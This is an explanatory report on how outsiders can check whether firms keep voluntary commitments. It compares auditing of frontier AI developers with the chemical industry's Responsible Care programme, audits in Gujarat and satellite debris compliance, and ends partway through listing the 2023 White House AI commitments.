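# Verifying that private firms keep voluntary commitments, and the oversight of frontier AI releases

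## What it means to verify a firm's voluntary promise

A voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise to follow a principle or practice that no law required it to accept. Governments and international bodies use such promises to limit the dangers of privately controlled technologies, such as chemical plants and satellites. Since 2023 they have also used them for artificial intelligence. The most important firms in this field are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies have promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish test results.

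Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true or a specific promise has been kept, using evidence that the claimant does not fully control. It is pressing for AI because the signatories of the 2026 White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

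Arms control is the familiar example of verification. A government that signs a missile treaty has bases at known places, a budget that its legislature votes on and declarations that it must file, and the other side can send inspectors to compare the declarations with the bases. A firm gives outsiders less to check. Its spending on safety testing is private, and it makes decisions in meetings that no outsider attends, on a timetable that depends on its competitors' launches. The managers who would have to call a product too risky to sell also want to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

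A voluntary promise is also less binding than a treaty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a firm can avoid being held to one: it may decline to join, join and do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or do it all in a way that nobody can check. The firm faces no penalty for any of these. It can also reinterpret a promise it has come to dislike, or withdraw from it.

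A treaty gives inspectors a right to look, whereas a frontier developer usually negotiates what its assessors will see, when, and what they may publish. Secrecy alone does not explain the difference because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers.

### The terms

*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company, whether to everyone or to selected customers. A developer that gives a new model to twenty banks has released it, even if the public cannot use it. *Internal deployment* is the company's own use of a model, often before release or without any release. Engineers might use a new model to write company software for months before any customer sees it. A promise to run safety tests "before release" does not require the company to run them before this internal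 use.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a hundred flawed programs and count how many it breaks into. Verification checks a firm's claims. If the developer says it ran this test before launch, an outsider might check this by obtaining the dated logs and repeating a sample of the runs. An *audit*, which is broader than either, is an independent examination of a firm's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, with access to non-public information. An auditor might spend three months reading decision records and interviewing staff, then report whether each launch followed the company's own policy.

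Verifying a firm's promise is different from evaluating its model, though people often confuse the two. An outside laboratory can measure a model's hacking ability well without knowing whether the developer kept a promise to withhold any model that scored too high.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Many of the promises are in these frameworks. Much of the public evidence is in *system cards*, which developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards.

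### Three questions about one promise

A hypothetical developer promises that before it releases any new model, outside experts will spend four weeks testing whether it can help with biological weapons. A year later, the developer has released three models. What would an outsider want to know?

Compliance, meaning whether the firm did what it promised, is easy to judge only if the promise is precise. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the example of OpenAI's first safety framework, which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative and will keep being refined". With wording like that, a reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine. They propose replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, a company would name the conditions under which it will consult outside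 experts, because a statement that it "may" consult them cannot be broken.

A firm may do what it promised for reasons other than the promise. The developer might have hired the same experts anyway because its customers or insurers wanted it to. Wang and colleagues recommend that firms publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they would otherwise have done. Such a report would help, though a firm has an obvious interest in crediting its own promise. Comparing signatories with firms that didn't sign could also mislead, since the signatories may already have been doing the work.

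A firm can keep a weak promise fully without reducing the risk. If it promises experts four weeks to test a model, for example, that may be too short, or the experts may look for the wrong thing. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the danger. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim without anyone being safer. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should also measure firms against outside standards.

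### When keeping a promise pays

Economists have a simple account of why people obey rules, and it also applies to firms. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, defined the deterrent, to a first approximation, as the probability of punishment times the punishment, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a certain $100 fine.

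For a voluntary promise, let *c* be the cost of keeping it, *p* the chance that somebody finds a breach and *L* the loss to the firm if they do. A firm that breaks the promise saves *c* and expects to lose *p* × *L*. A self-interested firm therefore keeps the promise when

*c* < *p* × *L*

Suppose that finishing the promised tests would delay a release and cost the developer $500 million in sales, while exposure of a breach would cost it $2 billion in lost customers and contracts. The developer then has a financial reason to keep its promise only if *p*, the chance of discovery, exceeds 25%. If *p* is 10%, the expected loss from a breach is $200 million, less than the cost of delay, so the firm launches early.

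Outsiders could change that by raising *p* above 25% or *L* above $5 billion. Nobody sets a fine for breaking a voluntary promise, so *L* depends on how customers, investors and the press react to the news. That leaves *p* for verification to change. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it.

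Two of Stigler's points about criminal law complicate the condition. Convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because obeying the law then gives less protection from punishment. If reviewers wrongly accuse a compliant firm with probability *f*, the condition becomes *c* < (*p* − *f*) × *L*, and a 5% rate of false accusation raises the threshold in the example from 25% to 30%. Stigler also warned against punishing small and large offences alike. If the press would treat a test that ended one day early as harshly as a test that never took place, a firm that is already one day short has little reason to run the rest of the test.

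The condition leaves out executives who believe that the tests are worth having and would run them even at *p* = 0. It also leaves out that a firm is made up of many people with different things to lose. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management, which raises *p*. They also describe employees who keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because a successful launch makes everyone richer.

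The formula includes reputation only as a possible loss, but a firm can also gain by proving its good conduct. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to do better with government buyers and insurers.

Liability also gives the firm a reason to keep its promise, because after an accident a court may make it pay even if nobody had noticed the broken promise. If keeping the promise cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points, that reduction is worth $200 million to the firm, and the chance of discovery now needs to exceed only 15%.

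The most serious omission is that the firm itself influences *p*. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. An AI vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm, and a business customer then decides how closely to watch. The chance of usable evidence rises with both auditability and watching. The vendor makes its system only as auditable as buyers require, since anything further costs money and invites penalties. A customer who would find it expensive to switch vendors watches less, because evidence of a fault would be of little use to it. This makes detection less likely, and the vendor then spends less on safety. They call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

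In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm with no precautions is 60%. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor's own precautions reduce it to 37%. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27%, and adding a strong independent audit reduces it to zero. The paper contains no data and the parameters are chosen for convenience, so the zero in particular deserves no weight. The useful results are the direction of these effects and that liability tied to actual harm improves the vendor's conduct even where detection is poor.

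### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a hundred firms have made the same promise and eighty keep it. A reviewer examines them all and correctly passes the eighty, but also passes half of the twenty that broke the promise. Ninety firms then pass, and eighty of them kept the promise. The review raises an outsider's confidence in a firm that passed from 80% to only about 89%. If the reviewer instead passes only 5% of the firms that broke the promise, which is one firm, then eighty-one firms pass and the outsider can be about 99% confident in each.

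If *b* is the share of breaching firms that pass, confidence that a firm kept its promise, given that it passed, is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*b*). How useful the report is therefore depends heavily on *b*, which readers can seldom estimate from what developers and their assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI up to December 2025 and found that public accounts often left out details of the method and sometimes did not name the assessor.

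The share of breaching firms that pass review, *b*, also affects the incentive condition. If the review is the only way to catch a breach, then *p* = 1 − *b*. The lax reviewer who passes half of the breaching firms still gives *p* = 50%, twice the 25% that the developer in the earlier example needed. So a review can be strict enough to deter a firm like that but too lenient to reassure the public much. Once *b* goes above 75%, the review no longer deters that firm either.

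Homewood and colleagues first give financial reasons why a reviewer might pass a firm that has broken its commitment. Reviewers want to keep large clients, small reviewers depend on them most, and a reviewer that also sells the firm consulting or model testing could lose that income too. But a reviewer's business also depends on its reputation, and firms tend to seek out reputable reviewers. No one yet knows how these incentives balance for AI.

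An honest reviewer can also go wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that correctly finds a company's flagship product well controlled but doesn't cover a riskier model running elsewhere in the company, or changes engineers make to the product's settings a week later. They propose grading audits by AI Assurance Level, from 1 to 4, to show how much confidence each one justifies. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system, with limited non-public information. A level 4 auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. So *b* may be uncomfortably high for a firm that sets out to deceive its auditor, even when the auditor is competent and independent.

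### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about a promise differs in how far the firm controls it. In order, from most control to least:

1. The firm's own statements, such as policies, blog posts and system cards. The firm decides what to publish. Wang and colleagues scored companies on this material alone, and they acknowledge that a firm may keep a promise and score zero because it published nothing about it.
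2. Structured self-reports, in which the firm answers questions that somebody else wrote. Gaps become visible and answers become comparable, but the firm still supplies every fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process as the first international one for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI.
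3. Tests that the firm permits. The findings are the tester's own, but the firm can choose the version of the model, the depth of access and the number of weeks. Most outside evaluators, Brundage and colleagues found, could only send a model queries and read its answers.
4. Inside access to logs, decision records, board minutes and staff. A firm would have to work hard to falsify all of these consistently. It can more easily leave something out, and a reviewer has no simple way to confirm that the list of models or training runs is complete.
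5. Measurements that the firm cannot prevent, such as tracking a satellite from the ground or testing a product bought over the counter. In AI these reach little beyond released products, and firms can sometimes narrow them. Burnat and Davidson point to X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, whose limits on automated data access block independent checks.

Evidence is harder to fake when the firm has less control over it, but it is not necessarily more informative on every question. An observer can learn from tracking data that an operator lowered a satellite's orbit, but not why. Outsiders are most likely to learn whether a promise changed a decision from inside access, for instance from the minutes of a meeting where one manager wanted to launch and another objected that doing so would break the company's promise.

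## Chemical manufacturers: Responsible Care and the choice of auditor

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged other chemical companies, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Trade associations rarely police their members like this. Jennifer Nash observes that they have done so only in industries the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

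Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. They promised, for example, to tell officials and the public promptly about chemical hazards and to keep reducing waste and emissions, though the codes did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the pollution requirement with a plan to use less office paper.

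Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the CMA, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The CMA had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote, a decade after the launch. A CMA board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust rules, which often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

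### Members and non-members

Outsiders could still check whether members polluted less by using data collected under a separate law. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their emissions of more than two hundred toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. The factories supply these figures themselves, but both members and non-members must file them.

King and Lenox used the reports to follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical's emissions by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol.

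They also needed to avoid penalising big plants for being big. For each sector and year they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, then scored each facility on the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size, sector and year

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more.

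The firms that joined in 1990 tended to be large, well known and concentrated in chemicals, as one would expect of companies with a lot to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than comparable firms and operated in dirtier parts of the industry. Although the programme was meant to speed up improvement, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on the relative emissions scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

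Non-members also improved more than members relative to the years before 1990. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most by drawing attention to the firms outside it.

Their explanation begins with adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme to attract the least desirable participants when outsiders cannot tell them apart from the rest. A clean company gains little from membership that is open to any company, but a dirty one gains more because, after an accident, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. In the incentive condition *c* < *p* × *L*, membership reduces the loss *L* from being caught without raising the chance *p* of getting caught. A company that feels safer may then put in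 less effort, which economists call moral hazard.

A programme that attracts heavy polluters can still succeed if it gets them to pollute less, and poor performers have the most to learn from better ones. The members' rate of improvement is therefore stronger evidence of success or failure than the membership list. King and Lenox also found no sign that the programme was increasingly selecting for heavy polluters, since firms that joined or left after 1990 looked much like the existing members.

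The finding that members improved more slowly than other firms is less certain than the finding that they were dirtier. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms, the programme's effect was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms and looked dirtier as a result. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

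### Separating the programme from the firms that joined

If the firms that join are those that find it hard to cut pollution, members will do badly even in a useful programme. The opposite bias arises when signatories were already doing what they pledged. To avoid both, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for instrumental variables, which here are factors that influenced whether a firm joined but had no direct effect on the pollution of the plant being studied.

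Their example is Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work. Membership covers the whole company, so a Dow plant in Louisiana joins too, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of the effect of membership. For companies with only one plant, they used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the CMA before Responsible Care existed.

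A working version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the simple comparison, members' toxic air pollution per employee was about 20% higher than that of non-members with similar recorded characteristics. After the correction for which firms joined, the gap was 3% to 5% and no longer statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. So most of the apparent difference came from the kind of firm that joined, as adverse selection would predict.

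The version published in 2013 reported a worse result. Using a larger sample of 3,278 plants, it estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The difference between the versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

The method's weak point is its assumption that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another plant owned by the same company. If Dow's engineers could copy the New Jersey equipment in Louisiana, the comparison would be inaccurate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this problem in statistical tests, but they acknowledge that no test can prove the assumption. They also had to estimate output from the number of employees, because plants do not publish how much they produce.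 Measuring output was a bigger problem for King and Lenox, who relied partly on a production ratio that plants reported inconsistently. After a 20% fall in output, one plant might enter 0.8 and another 80.

### Programmes that worked, and the move to certification

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe an academic debate over voluntary programmes, in which Khanna and Damon (1999) and Bi and Khanna (2012) argue that the programmes are quite effective in reducing pollution. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied. Lenox attributed most of the improvement to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members promised more than lower emissions, and they may have done better on emergency planning or worker safety.

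The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to manage than Responsible Care did, and regulation had already dampened competition between them. It also had the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice chose to show the agency its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the agency ordered a shutdown, whereas chemical companies that neglected Responsible Care faced no comparable threat.

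King later named two conditions for effective self-regulation in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Someone outside the industry must be able to put pressure on its members, and someone impartial must assess whether they comply. The chemical industry moved towards impartial assessment. By October 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. A federal government report cited by King said that his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

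The pollution studies can't show whether certification worked, because their data end in 1996 and 2001, before it was introduced. They cover the earlier programme, in which companies assessed their own compliance. Accidents were the original reason for Responsible Care, but they are hard to use as a measure because they are rare, and even a badly run plant can go for years without one.

### Auditors in Gujarat

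The best evidence on whether outside reviewers go easy on the companies that pay them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court set up a system of environmental audits in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential had to have an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

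The court had anticipated some of the risks. An auditing firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate. But the prices suggest that many auditors weren't doing proper audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites auditors and plants who said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

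Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left about half under the ordinary system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
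- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, so they could compare auditors' reports with the truth in both groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading looks more believable than a perfect one, but only 19% belonged there.

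Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the ordinary system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reforms cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the reforms simply attracted more honest auditors.

These results give a rare real-world estimate of *b*, the share of breaches that pass review. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant plant as a violator, *b* was about 65% under the ordinary system, and a passing result was correct about 66% of the time. With the reforms, *b* fell to about 14%, and a passing result was correct about 92% of the time.

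Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its responses to pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to pollution just above it, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the average reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

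The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can still invent the numbers, and one who is checked but still needs plants to hire them has a reason to be lenient. The researchers estimated the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the gross benefit at $7,300, but warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

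These audits were mandatory. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure, and the results went to a regulator with enforcement powers. The experiment therefore shows how auditors respond to incentives, but it is weak evidence of whether companies keep promises that no law requires. Better audits of a voluntary promise might produce equally honest reports without changing the company's behaviour if nobody acts on the reports.

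The conflict of interest is common, however. The audited company hired its own auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, and the signatories of the White House Accord have also agreed to hire theirs. Copying the Gujarat reforms exactly would not suit every industry. Where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in financial accounting, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year at a time.

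## Satellite operators: measuring compliance with debris guidelines from outside

Radars and telescopes on the ground track satellites whether or not the owners cooperate, so outsiders can find out whether a company has abandoned a satellite without hiring an auditor. This makes promises about space debris easier to check than most promises by private firms.

Space debris consists of human-made objects in orbit that no longer work, from whole satellites to tiny fragments. When these objects collide, they produce fragments that can cause further collisions. ESA (2026), the European Space Agency's latest annual report on the space environment, estimates that 54,000 objects larger than 10 cm were in orbit in August 2024, including about 9,300 active satellites. Even if launches stopped, collisions would keep adding debris in low orbit.

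Government space agencies wrote the guidelines for limiting debris, but limiting it now depends largely on companies. At the end of 2021 more than 4,800 satellites were working, the vast majority of them commercial, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's order *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022). Launches in 2025 added about 4,000 satellites, and much of the recent growth comes from constellations, which are fleets that operate as one system.

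### The voluntary rules

In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), a forum of space agencies that now has 13 members, agreed on debris guidelines. UNOOSA, the UN's space office, describes them as non-binding. They became the basis for UN guidelines that the General Assembly endorsed in December 2007. In 2019 a UN committee published broader guidelines for keeping space usable in the long term, covering national regulation, safe operation, international cooperation and research.

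The best-known rule concerns low orbit, the region up to 2,000 km above the Earth. Thin air there slows a satellite until it falls, but from the higher altitudes this can take centuries. In the 1990s NASA proposed a limit of 25 years after the end of a mission, as a compromise between reducing debris and saving the fuel needed to bring satellites down. Under the current guidelines (IADC 2025), an operator should either steer a satellite directly into the atmosphere or leave it in an orbit from which it will fall as soon as practicable, and within 25 years. The chance of success should be at least 90%, with a goal of 99%. Operators should also empty the fuel tanks and discharge the batteries, a step called passivation, so that a dead satellite does not explode.

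Geostationary satellites, about 35,786 km up, have no air to bring them down. Their operators should move them higher instead, into a nearly circular orbit that is above the old one by at least

235 + 1000 × *C* × (*A*/*m*) kilometres

where *C* measures how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, *A* is its area in square metres and *m* is its mass in kilograms without fuel. A satellite with *C* = 1.3 and 0.02 square metres per kilogram has to climb 261 km. Anyone who knows the design can compare that number with the tracked orbit.

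### From a radar track to a compliance share

ESA starts with catalogues of tracked objects, including one from the US military and one from Russia. Its analysts prefer not to ask owners when their missions ended. Owners could answer more accurately, but some would not reply and the analysts cannot identify all of them, so the data would be better for some operators than for others.

The analysts infer the end of a mission from the satellite's track. A working satellite with thrusters makes small corrections to hold its orbit, and the analysts treat its mission as over once a full calendar year passes without one. This is why the 2026 figures for satellites in low orbit stop at 2024. Satellites without thrusters never make corrections, so the analysts estimate their mission length from satellites of the same type that do.

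The analysts then predict when the satellite will fall. They use a stretch of its track without manoeuvres to work out how much the air slows it, then project the orbit forward using a forecast of solar activity, which affects the drag. This activity rises and falls over about 11 years, so whether a satellite meets a short limit can depend on when it starts its descent. If the first estimate is between 5 and 50 years, they repeat the calculation for a start in each year of the cycle and usually take the median.

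Suppose a satellite would take 80 years to fall from its working orbit, and its operator lowers it so that it will fall in 20. The maneuver counts as a successful attempt under the 25-year limit but an insufficient attempt under a five-year limit. Leaving the satellite in its working orbit would have counted as no attempt. A satellite whose working orbit is low enough for it to fall within the limit without being lowered is "naturally compliant".

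Tracking misses some important conduct. Emptying a fuel tank can look like an ordinary course correction, so ESA does not measure passivation. A satellite whose electronics failed suddenly can look the same as one its operator abandoned to save fuel. The yearly shares are also estimates, which ESA revises as its forecasts and methods change.

### What the figures show

For satellites in low orbit whose missions ended between 2020 and 2024, adding up ESA's categories gives these shares:

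| Satellite mass | Meets 25-year limit | Meets 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10–100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | about 40% |

The heaviest satellites, which could produce the most debris, have the worst compliance. About 39% of them were left in orbits that broke the 25-year limit, with no visible attempt to move them. In the incentive condition *c* < *p* × *L*, the chance of discovery *p* is close to 1 for a satellite that size. Some of the 39% must have broken down before their operators could move them, but the figure still suggests that near-certain discovery is not enough when the loss *L* is small. ESA deliberately leaves owners' names out of its report, which keeps that loss small in one respect.

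The high score for satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg needs careful reading because constellations dominate this group. Some 40% of the satellites were in naturally compliant orbits and stayed there. Another 51% were also in compliant orbits, but their operators took steps to dispose of them anyway. Operators moved fewer than 1% from an orbit that broke the limit to one that met it. So for most of these satellites, operators did more than the guideline required, but tracking cannot show whether the guideline influenced them. Some may have chosen a low orbit to comply, and others for faster communications.

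ESA charts compliance separately for commercial, civil, defence and amateur missions but gives no percentages. The closest available comparison is between constellations, which are mostly commercial, and other satellites. Nearly 90% of constellation satellites comply naturally with the 25-year limit because of their operating orbits. A single company can also change the global figures. The worldwide share of successful disposals rose visibly when one operator brought down its old communications constellation in 2018 and 2019.

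Rocket bodies, the upper stages that carry satellites into orbit, give a clearer sign of deliberate effort. Over the past decade, the share that operators steered back into the atmosphere rose from 10% to over 65%. ESA also reports results for objects that would have broken the 25-year limit if left alone. In recent years, between 45% and 90% of such rocket bodies met the limit, depending on the year. For satellites, the share ranged from 5% to 85% over the past decade and trended upward. Under a five-year limit, the ranges fall to 30–80% for rocket bodies and 5–65% for satellites.

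ESA's analysts calculate that the 25-year limit slows the growth of debris but cannot reverse it, so even full compliance would not solve the problem. If present trends continue for 200 years, their index of collision and explosion risk will reach four times the level they consider a first target for sustainability. They also judge that the common goal of 90% successful disposal is too low and that the rate needs to approach 100%.

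### How the guideline became a licence condition

A satellite company needs permission to use radio frequencies, which in the United States comes from the FCC. From 2004 the agency required applicants to describe how they would dispose of their satellites. Its rules did not mention the international 25-year guideline, but it consistently applied that benchmark in licensing decisions. A company could therefore ignore the guideline only if it did not need an American licence.

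In September 2022 the FCC shortened the period to five years and wrote it into its rules. The limit applies to satellites that end their missions in low orbit or pass through it, and that will re-enter the atmosphere uncontrolled. It also covers foreign satellites whose operators want access to the American market. The rule took effect after an August notice in the Federal Register (2024).

Companies disagreed about the change. Eutelsat and Kepler wanted to keep the 25-year limit, whose supporters cited a NASA study which found that a five-year rule would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years, which NASA called "not a statistically significant benefit". Darren McKnight, who commented on the proposal, replied that the study left out debris created below about 800 km because it falls out of orbit within decades. Such debris can disable working satellites before it falls. A satellite that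 drifts for 25 years makes about 135,000 uncontrolled orbits and passes through the altitudes of some 800 active spacecraft. The FCC found the case for five years more persuasive, which seems right for a rule meant to protect both today's operators and future ones.

SpaceX supported faster disposal and argued that 25 years was much longer than most modern missions needed. The rule would have required little change from large constellation operators, since many of them, according to the IADC, already plan to have dead satellites out of orbit within weeks or months. Operators of 10–100 kg satellites would have to change more, because a third of the satellites in that range that ended their missions between 2020 and 2024 would have failed a five-year limit.

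A regulator can threaten to penalise a licensed operator, but it still approves the operator's plan years before anyone can see the result. A satellite launched in 2025 that works for five years has until 2035 to come down. ESA's method shortens the wait because analysts can predict the outcome about a year after the last manoeuvre.

The FCC is now changing how it examines those plans. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), adopted in July, replaces the satellite licensing rules with a new set under which the agency presumes an application is acceptable if the applicant certifies that it follows the rules. The agency may also grant a licence conditionally before it has settled questions about debris. Parts of the new system had to wait for review by the Office of Management and Budget, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Relying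 on certification makes later measurement more important, and the order helps with this by requiring operators to share data on the positions and movements of their satellites (FCC, 2026).

Rocket bodies may not face a similar rule. *Space Debris Regulations*, from the industry site SpaceNexus, reports that in early 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration withdrew its proposed 25-year limit for upper stages.

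### Ratings and charters

Other schemes are more demanding than the guidelines. In 2023 ESA adopted a five-year deorbit limit for its own projects, along with a cap of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that a dead satellite hits anything larger than 1 cm before it falls. ESA cannot impose these rules on companies but hopes to lead by example. Companies can sign the Zero Debris Charter, a non-binding set of targets for 2030, or submit a mission to the Space Sustainability Rating for a score.

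A rating can cover conduct that radar misses, such as how an applicant plans to drain a satellite's batteries. But the assessors depend on documents from the operator, and a company with a poor record can choose not to apply. A rating that publishes both high and low scores is more likely to attract cleaner firms, unlike Responsible Care, which drew in dirtier ones.

### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

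Satellites are easy to check because operators cannot hide them and observers can use physics to judge compliance from a satellite's motion. A satellite that stops correcting its orbit drifts, and observers can estimate from its track roughly when it will fall. Governments built the tracking networks for their own purposes, so no operator can cut off the data.

AI developers' commitments mostly cover activities that outsiders cannot see, including training and internal deployment. A skipped safety test leaves no public trace, and outsiders have no catalogue in which to check a developer's claim that it has paused training.

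Outsiders can observe a few things without the developer's help. They can see whether a model is publicly available, although they may miss a private release to selected customers. They can also record dates, which is enough to test a promise to publish a system card no later than the model's release. If they saved last year's safety framework, they can compare it with this year's and find promises that the developer has weakened or removed.

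The fourth is the behaviour of public models. If a developer promises that its chatbot will refuse to help with biological weapons, anyone with an account can test whether it does. The results apply only to the version the company is running that day, with whatever filters it has added. They do not show how a model behaves when the company's own staff use it without those filters.

These facts support weaker conclusions than a satellite's track does. A model given four weeks of safety tests and one given four days can reach the public on the same date, with similar documents and similar answers. The closest equivalent in space is passivation, which happens inside the satellite. Observers cannot distinguish it from routine operation, and ESA's analysts decline to guess about it. Evidence about an AI developer's training runs, internal deployment or unpublished tests has to come from inside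 the company.

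## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring AI firms from public documents

Most of what AI companies promised the White House in 2023 happens inside the companies, but the first comprehensive attempt to check those promises used only what the companies had published. The companies made eight commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon.
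2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who has them can run the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, for example by paying rewards.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
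7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
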